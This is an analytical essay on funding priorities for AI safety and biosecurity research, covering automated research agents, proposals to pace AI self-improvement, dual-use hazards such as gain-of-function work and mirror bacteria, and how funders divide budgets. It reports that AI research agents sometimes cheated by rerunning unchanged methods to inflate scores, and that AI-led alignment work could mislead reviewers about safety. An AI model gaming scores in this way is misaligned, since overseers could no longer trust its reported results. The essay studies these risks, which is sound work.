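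For problems that a test can score, paying people to search for training methods by hand already looks like poor value. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so a full run by five agents costs at most about $960, not counting the computing needed to train the small models. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200. Starting the agents from human ideas also didn't improve their results.

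Agents have done much worse on work without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed and rejected both of the agents' results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

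The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they showed poor research judgement. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

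Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the work, may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and the results could soon change these findings.

Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. An agent can make up for poor judgement by trying many things when it can measure success every half hour, but not when it has to decide what would count as an answer.

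The same distinction applies to companies' claims. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. This is useful evidence about engineering work, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page safety document doesn't mention it. The announcement provides little evidence about whether the system could choose a good research question.

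*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, raises a more basic objection, that AI systems doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards AI systems for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

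Combining results is also risky, because they may share errors. If three safety tests each miss a danger 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it in only 0.8% of cases. If the same AI system designed all three, they might all fail in the same cases, and the figure could be as high as 20%. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake, but here people might discover it only after releasing the dangerous system.

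People share blind spots too, and imperfect AI research may be the only kind a funder with a 14-month deadline can get in time. These are good reasons to use AI for work that someone can check, but much weaker reasons to rely on it for the final judgement that a system is safe, where a confident wrong answer could be worse than no answer.

Funders should therefore let AI search for solutions where reliable tests exist, and pay people now to build the missing tests. Chen and colleagues say that new or rare failures often have no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Methods for supervising research that people can't easily judge should also come early, because anyone who wants to hand safety research over to AI will need them first. Even scored work needs supervision, since 39 of the 1,601 methods in the Anthropic study involved cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had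 retested an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

### Laboratories, factories and politics

AI can speed up research much less when most of the time is spent waiting for something to happen. Two projects might each take 30 months, one with 24 months of analysis and 6 of experiments, the other with 6 months of analysis and 24 of trials and manufacturing. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the first will take about 8 months and the second nearly 25.

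In biosecurity, analysing sewage data and writing better DNA screening software belong mainly to the first type, so they are good candidates for AI help. A funder who expects that help soon can delay some of this work. But Esvelt's proposed trial of far-UVC light would follow the occupants of buildings for a year, and reasoning alone could not show sooner whether they caught fewer infections or whether decades of exposure are safe. New respirators also still have to be made in a factory, however quickly someone designs them.

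The automated laboratories that Teran's experts expect may also speed up some physical work, though they would help more with developing a vaccine than with testing it in people. They could also help an attacker, in which case physical defences would be needed sooner but would not be much quicker to build.

For slow physical work, waiting for better AI is usually the worst choice. A funder should either start now or, if the work can't be finished in time, buy something that already exists, such as current respirators instead of an improved design. Starting is easier to justify for defences that help in many outbreaks. An air-cleaning system that is finished too late for one pandemic can still save lives in the next, so the five-year programme in the example would keep much more of its value if it were developing such a system.

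AI could also speed up some governance work more than the rest. It could help draft a treaty or compare the laws of 50 countries within days, but governments would still have to trust each other enough to sign the treaty. Hardware that lets inspectors verify how companies use chips has to be designed, manufactured and installed, and companies have to accept it. Work on reaching agreement and developing the hardware should therefore start before work on the final policy text, although negotiators will need at least a rough draft to discuss.

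### Demand for ways to pace AI

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the automation of AI research. It says that companies and countries may need extra time to deal with new risks, but that competition discourages any of them from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) later reported more than 1,300.

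The letter asks for research and institutions. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The letter is strong evidence that people inside the companies want the option to slow down, but not that the tools are feasible. The signatories also work for companies that the resulting rules would cover.

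Governments had already begun to intervene without such tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

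The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would buy if companies applied them from January 2027.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. All these figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer waiting period generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in an AI model.

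Even a two-month delay could matter for research priorities, because it would help every programme with the same deadline. If a 70% chance of a decision is spread evenly over three years, the decision has about a 2% chance of coming in any given month. Two more months would then raise a one-year programme's chance of finishing in time by about 4 percentage points, which is worth 2 units if the programme is worth 50. Across 100 such programmes, the gain would be 200 units, twice what the five-year programme could achieve even if it finished in time.

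A waiting period only works if outsiders can tell whether a company is keeping to it. Researchers would need to define how much better a model must be before the rule applies, and find a way to detect whether staff are using the model for forbidden work. Even with unusual access at Anthropic, METR's evaluators could not publish most of their best evidence. It would be useful to study how inspectors could prove compliance without revealing secrets that help competitors.

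Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models until their safety measures catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American limits on AI development would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to learn from. Evidence on how much Chinese companies depend on American models would be valuable, because fear of losing to China is one of the main objections to slowing down.

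The political demand may not last. The Indian Express reports that several leading AI companies supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive opposed it. Company money could also make the topic less neglected, although a regulator would have good reason to prefer inspection methods that weren't funded by the companies it inspects. Fist and colleagues consider verification technology worthwhile despite the uncertainty, partly because rivals who distrust each other can't make an agreement without it.

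Research on pacing has its own deadline. If OpenAI meets its target for 2028, a verification method that takes five years to develop will be ready long after the period it was meant to cover. Funders should first pay for methods that inspectors could use within a year, even if a determined company could sometimes evade them.

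## When can research do more harm than good?

A research project can answer its question and still leave the world worse off. The formula that multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness can give such a project a low score, but not a negative one. The same is true of a survey scale from 1 to 5, though *AI Security Priorities* let its experts score harmful projects at –10. Ignoring harm is reasonable for most research, because the return on research and development has generally been very good, as Clancy notes in *When Technology Goes Bad*. It is less reasonable for dual-use research, whose results can be used both to protect and to harm.

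### Adding a term for harm

The simplest correction is to subtract the expected harm:

Net value = expected benefit – (chance of misuse or accident × harm it would cause)

In this invented example, project A has the larger benefit but project B is safer.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 100 units | 60 units |
| Chance of serious misuse or accident | 1% | 0% |
| Harm if it happens | 5,000 units | None |
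| Expected harm | 50 units | 0 units |
| Net value | 50 units | 60 units |

A would rank first on benefit alone. When harm is included, A ranks below B if the chance of misuse exceeds 0.8%, and is worse than doing nothing if that chance exceeds 2%.

Nobody can measure such a small chance precisely, and the uncertainty makes A look worse. Suppose reviewers think 0.1% and 5% are equally likely to be right. The average is 2.55%, which makes A worth –27.5 units. Reviewers might instead settle on a lower figure, such as 0.7%, which would make A worth 65 units and mistakenly put it first. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, likewise treat uncertainty about a danger as a reason for caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that finding out how dangerous the work is can be very valuable. In the example,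 a reviewer who could learn the true figure would choose A at 0.1% and B at 5%, for an average of 77.5 units, which is 17.5 more than choosing B without knowing.

The harm term should include only the harm that the project adds. If the same result is already in a textbook, or another laboratory will publish it next month, stopping the project prevents very little harm. It also loses very little benefit, so the benefit term has to be limited to what the project adds too.

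### Information that helps an attacker

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, or a general idea, since just knowing that something is possible may encourage a capable person to try it. Even well-known facts can create an "attention hazard" if someone points out which of them would be most useful to an attacker.

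Attention hazards are a problem for anyone who ranks threats, because a good public list of a country's worst vulnerabilities also helps attackers choose targets. Lewis and colleagues report that al-Qaeda started its biological weapons programme because of American concern about bioterrorism. Bostrom hopes that studying risks reduces them on balance, but he doesn't try to show that it does.

A fact's danger depends on who might use it. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing an easy discovery, because those states probably know it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery alone. The hardest missing piece of a dangerous project is usually the most hazardous to publish, and it may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result.

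A 2001 paper on mousepox shows why it helps to consider the dangers of research before it begins. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations found that their modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published, while others credited it with prompting work on drugs to treat smallpox. Another group from the same institution argued that the result was predictable. If so, a reviewer could have weighed the danger before the experiment, when it could still be called off.

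### Making pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as spreading more easily. The dispute over it became prominent in 2011, after two research groups found that H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people, could become contagious among mammals. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing the work. A moratorium followed but later mostly ended, with new checks on proposals before they were funded.

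Supporters say knowing which mutations to look for helps health services spot dangerous strains. Opponents reply that the researchers were creating a risk instead of addressing one, and that publishing the viruses' sequences would make an attacker's work much easier. H5N1 killed 454 (53%) of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections that WHO had counted since 2003. That percentage probably overstates the danger, since mild infections are easier to miss. But the 1918 influenza caused at least 50 million deaths while killing only about 2.5% of those infected.

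Research can also cause harm by accident. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* describes incidents at three laboratories in 2003 and 2004 that infected six people with the original SARS virus. It also reports that the 1977 influenza epidemic probably began with a Soviet vaccine trial or a laboratory release.

Opponents of enhancing pathogens have the better argument about priorities. Knowing which mutations make a virus more dangerous is only useful if surveillance teams find them in time and a government acts. Developing vaccines against a whole family of viruses would prepare for the same threat without creating a more dangerous strain. A proposal to enhance a pathogen should therefore have to show what it would add to this safer vaccine work.

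In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but the new policy covers research on any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Borderline projects can still receive federal funding after a review that includes an independent body.

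Moving away from lists addresses a weakness that Lewis and colleagues had warned about, which is that it was easy to imagine hazardous work the lists would miss. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes case-by-case review for the same reason. But broad rules are harder to predict. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter control, who fears that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the paper on information hazards with Lewis, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease.

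There is already some evidence of excessive caution. Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025 under an earlier presidential order, and Huxiu reports that the projects remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so the potential harm from many of them should be small. Tuberculosis research also receives little money relative to the number of deaths the disease causes, which makes each mistaken pause more harmful. Meanwhile, the government would need a new law to control most privately funded work.

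### Mirror bacteria

The case against creating mirror bacteria is much stronger. In 2024 a group of scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a microbe whose molecules are all reversed. In theory, it could threaten many other species as well as humans.

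A release of mirror bacteria could do so much harm that even a tiny chance of one outweighs an ordinary scientific benefit. For example, if creating the bacteria would do 100 units of good and a release would do 10 million units of harm, the work is worthwhile only if the chance of a release is below 1 in 100,000. No laboratory could honestly promise a chance that low for an organism nobody has studied.

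Stopping now would also cause fairly little disruption, because no company or patient depends on mirror bacteria. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews past attempts to restrict technologies and finds that bans tend to work when few people want the technology, when it needs large and visible facilities, or when one authority can decide. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and the bans met little resistance because few people wanted the technology. Mirror bacteria meet at least the first condition for now.

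The new American policy includes mirror organisms in its funding ban, but Huxiu reports that scientists are divided. A sensible rule must separate work towards a living, reproducing organism from work on individual mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce. It must also allow research on defences, because another country might ignore the ban. A ranking should therefore score different kinds of mirror-life research separately. Building the organism belongs at the bottom with a negative score, but research on how people could detect or survive it may belong near the top.

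### Safety research that speeds up AI

AI safety research can do harm by making AI more capable before anyone knows how to control it. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey worried that research on the top-ranked topic, forecasting which abilities appear as models grow, could advance dual-use capabilities and cancel out the safety benefits. Regulators can use a method that predicts a large model's abilities from small ones as a warning, but companies can also use it to decide which large model to build. The promise score doesn't account for this concern, so the topic lost no points for it.

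The respondent suggested giving the money to independent researchers and academic laboratories, with access to leading models, so that the grant wouldn't directly subsidise a company's next product. The company could still read the results, so the funder would also have to decide what to publish.

The harm from such side effects can be roughly estimated using the example of a 70% chance of a decision within three years, where each month carries about a 2% chance of the decision. If 100 one-year programmes worth 50 units each share the deadline, research that brings it forward by a week reduces their combined value by about 22 units. A safety project worth 50 units would still be worth funding if it sped up AI by one week, but not if it sped it up by three.

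Few academic projects could speed up a whole industry by even a day. The main exceptions are general training methods that every developer can use, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers suggests that safety work and product work overlap a good deal, but it doesn't measure how much that overlap sped up AI progress.

The more recent work on automated alignment researchers raises the same issue. Replacing the safety test given to Chen and colleagues' agents with a programming test would turn much the same system into a tool for improving capabilities. Companies already have strong reasons to build such tools, so the research probably added less to capabilities than the similarity between the two systems suggests.

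Overlap can also be useful, because companies readily adopt a safety method that improves their product but may need a law to make them adopt one that slows it down. Funders should still be cautious about paying for methods that improve products, since companies will probably develop them anyway. There is a better case for funding work such as testing whether monitors catch a misbehaving agent, which is little help to a developer trying to make the agent more capable. Even that work could do harm if good monitoring leads a company to release a dangerous system sooner. Critch made a similar objection to research that would help companies deploy fleets of agents.

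### Can anyone label a technology protective in advance?

Differential technology development is a rule for dealing with these side effects. It asks funders to speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, take clean energy as their model, since governments helped low-emission technologies to advance ahead of dirtier ones. They describe three kinds of technology worth speeding up:

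- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as a built-in weak point would do for a laboratory pathogen.
- Defensive technologies leave it alone but limit the damage, as respirators do.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, such as a way to vaccinate wild animals without a self-spreading virus.

The rule appeals to people who doubt that bans can last. Sandberg, who helped formulate it, points out that none of the bans he reviewed was watertight. If someone will eventually develop a dangerous technology anyway, having a defence by then matters a great deal. New funding for a defence also provokes less opposition than a threat to an existing field.

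But the rule only works if people can tell which technologies are protective, and they have a mixed record of doing so. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

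Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Physicists could tell before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives. By this standard, respirators and clean air are easy to classify, because better filters are hard to use as weapons. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to classify, which is a serious problem for applying the rule to AI.

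For example, War on the Rocks treats it as an open question whether software that finds security flaws will help attackers or defenders more. The answer may depend less on the software than on who gets it first and how quickly they can repair the flaws it finds. A funder could decide to support the software only if hospitals and power companies get it before everyone else, for example six months early.

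Research on a protective tool can also be hazardous. Answering Aharony's question about how far a biological design can stray from known sequences and still work would help improve DNA screening, but a detailed public answer could help someone evade it. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises researchers who find a flaw in screening software to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard. The question can keep its high rank if researchers follow that advice and share their findings with the screening companies before telling anyone else. A plan to publish everything at once would deserve a much lower score.

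The people who know a technology best are often unreliable judges of it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that scientists and companies often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, so the scientists and companies have little incentive to be honest about how dangerous they think it is. An outside judge may be more neutral but know less.

Having more funders assess a dangerous project helps only if they share what they know. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project separately, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving it. The chance that at least one will fund it is 65%, and with 20 funders it rises to 88%. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse. Separate decisions help beneficial projects, however. If each of ten funders has a 10% chance of recognising a good idea for a respirator, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it.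 Funders should therefore back defensive projects without waiting for agreement, but consult one another before backing a dangerous one, and treat another funder's refusal as evidence against it.

### The cost of secrecy

Keeping hazardous results secret reduces the potential harm, but it can also reduce the benefit. Around 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. A journal let them withhold the toxin's genetic sequence, so few other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than people thought. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the secrecy may also have increased the risk, even though the researchers were trying to act responsibly.

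A late attempt to keep research secret can be worse than no attempt. When people argue publicly over whether to suppress a paper, attackers learn that it is worth reading. Bostrom adds that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may take it as a sign that the idea is valuable.

Priority rankings have the same problem when the reasons behind them are secret. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament had a defensible reason not to ask for written explanations of the pathogen forecasts. A careful argument for a high estimate might have described a workable attack. But without those explanations, neither funders nor anyone else can check why the experts put the risk of extinction so much higher than the superforecasters did. Williams says it is unclear which group to trust.

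Withholding reasons also protects bad arguments. An expert who exaggerates a threat can say the details are too dangerous to share, just as an expert who knows something alarming can. The problem extends beyond biology. Rethink Priorities restricted access to the results of its AI governance survey, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such secrecy prevents harm or mainly saves someone from embarrassment or competition.

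Lewis and colleagues recommend looking for options between full openness and full secrecy, such as vetting who gets access to information. For a ranking, the organisers could publish the scores, the method and the number of raters, then show the sensitive reasons to a few reviewers with no stake in the result. The reviewers could report whether those reasons support the scores without disclosing the reasons themselves. Including someone who doubts the threat would make their verdict more convincing. If the organisers won't allow such a review, a funder should give the ranking much less weight than one whose reasoning anyone can check.

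## How should money be divided, and who should decide?

Ranking research agendas by importance isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget. When returns diminish, the top-ranked agenda can deserve the smallest share of new money, because earlier grants have already paid for its cheapest progress. The division also depends on whose judgement informs the ranking, and in AI safety a few donors and the experts they consult have much of the influence.

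### Splitting $10 million three ways

In this invented example, a funder has $10 million to add to three agendas. Each agenda has logarithmic returns, so every doubling of its funding does the same amount of good, and that amount is the agenda's weight.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Current funding | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Weight / current funding | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
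| Best share of the new money | $1.5 million | $4.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Funding afterwards | $11.5 million | $6.9 million | $4.6 million |
| Weight / funding afterwards | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is proportional to an agenda's weight divided by its funding. If that ratio is higher in one agenda than in another, moving a dollar from the second to the first does more good, so the best split makes all three ratios equal. That means dividing the total of $23 million in proportion to the weights, with 50% in A, 30% in B and 20% in C. Each agenda's share of the new money is its part of that total minus the funding it already has.

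The first $330,000 should all go to C, which brings C's ratio down to B's. B and C should then share the money until the funder has spent $7 million in total, and A should receive money only after that. A funder with less than $7 million should therefore give nothing to A, even though A has the highest weight.

The best split does 10.8 units of good, and an equal three-way split does 10.6. Giving everything to A does 5 units, to B 7.8 and to C 6.9. Spreading the money therefore matters much more here than getting the exact shares right, which is reassuring because nobody knows the weights precisely.

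The split also depends on what other funders plan to do. If another donor has already committed $5 million to C, the best division of the $10 million becomes $3.75 million for A, $6.25 million for B and nothing for C. Two funders who don't share their plans could easily both fill the same gap.

### Moral views, learning and skills

A funder may also be unsure which moral view to act on. Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, dealt with this when he led it. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts, morality or method that favours a certain kind of giving. His policy was to put substantial resources behind each worldview that he and his colleagues found highly plausible.

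He compares malaria prevention with campaigns against caging hens. By his 2016 estimates, $100 could save about one year of human life or do hens as much good as 10,000 years of life. Someone who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen's would still conclude that the campaigns do 100 times as much good, while someone who gives hens no moral weight would see no value in them. The choice between biosecurity and AI safety raises a milder form of the same problem, because it depends partly on how much future generations count.

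Karnofsky's case for splitting the money relies on diminishing returns. He guesses that in a field like AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the budget evenly does 14 units of good, while putting it all behind the best does 10. Concentrating beats an even spread only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

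This calculation assumes that the good done under different worldviews is comparable, which Karnofsky doubts. He therefore adds an argument about fairness. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would become rich might agree that whoever did would also support the others' causes. The rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while the others would gain far more. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposes a separate "bucket" of money for each worldview, with sizes that reflect how likely the worldview is to be right, how much is at stake and what such fairness agreements would require.

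The fairness argument is appealing, but the funder still decides which worldviews are plausible enough to get a bucket.

Spreading money also helps a funder learn whether its judgement is sound. Suppose it backs long shots that it thinks each have a 20% chance of success. A single failure teaches it very little, because each bet was likely to fail. If ten independent bets all failed, the funder should start to doubt its judgement, because that would happen only 11% of the time if its estimates were right. Karnofsky makes this point but admits that one organisation's bets share the same reasoning, so they are less independent than they look. Having staff in several fields also lets a funder move quickly if its views change.

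Researchers' skills set another limit. A grant can't turn a virologist into an expert on neural networks within a year, so once the best-qualified people in an agenda have enough money, more funding goes to weaker projects. Similarly, Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in a funder having one full-time staff member on a cause, with feedback from one to three others, but expected rapidly diminishing returns from adding more.

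### The case for concentrating

Small donors have little reason to spread their money. In the three-agenda example, anyone giving less than $330,000 should give it all to C. Karnofsky likewise doesn't advise people who give $100 or even $100,000 a year to diversify.

A large funder should concentrate its money on one agenda if it is confident that this agenda is enormously more valuable than the others. To justify giving A the whole $10 million, its weight would have to be at least 40, or 20 times C's. Some people believe that one danger exceeds the rest by this much. They can also argue that even a 1–10% chance of being right justifies concentrating if the agenda would then be 10,000 times better. Karnofsky distrusts such calculations and tends to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value. His judgement is reasonable, but it won't persuade anyone who trusts the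 calculation.

He accepts that investors' reasons for diversifying don't apply to charities, which is another part of the case for concentration. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a charity whose grants all fail has done no good but isn't ruined. Concentration also makes sense for projects with a high minimum cost.

Not every funder needs a balanced portfolio, as long as the field as a whole has one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the fund recommended grants to 89 organisations that year, with 86% of the money going to AI and 7% to biosecurity. A specialised funder can get to know one area very well, but several funders may choose the same area, each assuming that someone else is covering the others.

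### From judgements to grants

None of the three funders described here simply works down a ranked list of research questions. At Coefficient Giving, priorities depend mostly on what individual staff members look for. Its *Grantmaking Process* explains that staff usually find potential grantees themselves, though it sometimes runs open calls. If senior staff share an investigator's interest, the investigation goes ahead, typically taking one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator's manager and senior leadership then decide whether to approve the grant. An outside funding partner does legal checks and makes the formal decision, but over 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage go through.

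Coefficient Giving therefore judges priorities internally, often before an applicant has written anything. This lets a knowledgeable person act on a promising idea that no committee would have thought to request. It can also put researchers the staff don't know at a disadvantage. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many team members have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. These ties provide useful information but also make it easier to overlook outsiders.

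The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more mathematical procedure, the "S-process", where S stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, who scored AI research areas in 2020, developed it with Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. It works as follows:

1. Evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding.
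2. They discuss the applications and adjust their estimates.
3. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct more of his money.
4. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns, and each gives the next sum to the applicant where they think it would do the most good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes this step.
5. Tallinn makes the final decision on each grant.

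As in the three-agenda example, this procedure gives an applicant lower priority as it receives more money. It also lets a recommender fund an applicant that nobody else likes, whereas a simple average would hide that disagreement. But the inputs are still guesses, and Tallinn decides how much each person's guesses count.

The UK's Alignment Project works more like a traditional research council. Applicants to its first round had six weeks to submit an expression of interest. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team can deliver. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. A panel that didn't include the sponsors then assessed the proposals. Each of the project's funders could also score applications by its own criteria.

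The UK AI Security Institute awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round of its alignment funding programme, according to *The Alignment Project*. The institute judges relevance by fit with the programme's aims and particularly welcomes work in its priority areas, so it makes the most important choices before anyone applies. None of the five criteria covers whether someone else would pay for the work, so the programme could easily support research that a company would have funded anyway. Despite its earlier plans, the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

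Funders can have a stake in the research even when a government is involved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support the project, and Granted AI reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. When the UK government launched the project, it said that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and help Britain keep its competitive edge.

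The UK AI Security Institute used a much wider group of reviewers for another of its programmes, which offered grants to protect infrastructure and social systems from AI risks. More than 150 external reviewers shortlisted 82 of over 300 applications, and an expert panel helped reduce these to 20. A process like this makes funding less dependent on one person's contacts. But the reviewers chose between proposals on a theme that the institute had already picked.

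### Few funders and a narrow group of experts

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is highly concentrated. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025, a little over 70% of the total for the funders it lists. It expects Coefficient Giving to give $1 billion in 2026, which would be about 55% of the total because other donors are also expected to give more. These are rough estimates that count some grants twice and leave out most government and company spending. One of the new donors is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the field may come to depend less on one philanthropist and more on an AI company's success.

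A dominant funder can also influence who counts as an expert. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) describes a selective training programme with around 100 scholars a year. Over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. If surveys later ask these alumni to rank research topics, their answers won't be fully independent of the choices that brought them into the field.

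Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make the best-known argument against this concentration. They worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge with ties to some of these donors, and Luke Kemp also led the exercise that produced the 80 questions on British biological security. Their target is the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the most influential way of studying existential risk. It combines three beliefs:

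- Technology should allow people to become something more than human.
- The right action is the one that produces the most total well-being.
- Effects on the distant future can matter more than anything that happens to people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of moral theories that includes the second belief. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they argue that when nobody knows which view is right, it is dangerous to let one group's values determine policies that affect everyone.

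They also show how those values can be hidden in definitions. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk, a permanent end to technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe. The definition therefore covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major new technology. Anyone who used it to rank research could give high priority to preventing stagnation without noticing they had made a moral choice.

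In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp point out that researchers in the field have advised the British government and influenced a report by the UN Secretary-General. This is their response to the suggestion that scholars only explore ideas and don't make decisions. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, separate the study of extinction from the question of how bad it would be, and use deliberative processes to involve more people.

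Defenders of specialised funding can reply that no single field has to represent everyone's values. People who care unusually strongly about the distant future control a tiny share of the world's research money. This is a good defence of their right to fund what they like, but it is much weaker once their research agenda becomes the basis for laws, because those laws also affect people who never chose those priorities.

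In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) object to how AI safety defines its subject. They say large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They argue that technical work alone can't limit the dangers of AI, and that doing so requires a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. Companies' failure to use existing safety methods, noted in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, supports their view.

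More recent work tries to bring the two sides together. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that all efforts to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, should be judged on their merits. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds considerable overlap in the outcomes that the rival groups want. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana complains that a broad definition confuses threats to civilisation with disputes about diversity in AI-generated images. His complaint is a reason to score these problems separately, but not to exclude any of them. Some may deserve lower priority, but a ranking can only show this for the problems it includes.

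### Would a wider panel choose differently?

The usual objection to wider participation is that most people don't know enough to judge technical research. A randomly chosen citizen can't tell whether a new way of monitoring AI agents is likely to work. Stanford Ethics in Society suggests that community groups may have important knowledge to contribute to AI safety, but admits that their exact role is unclear.

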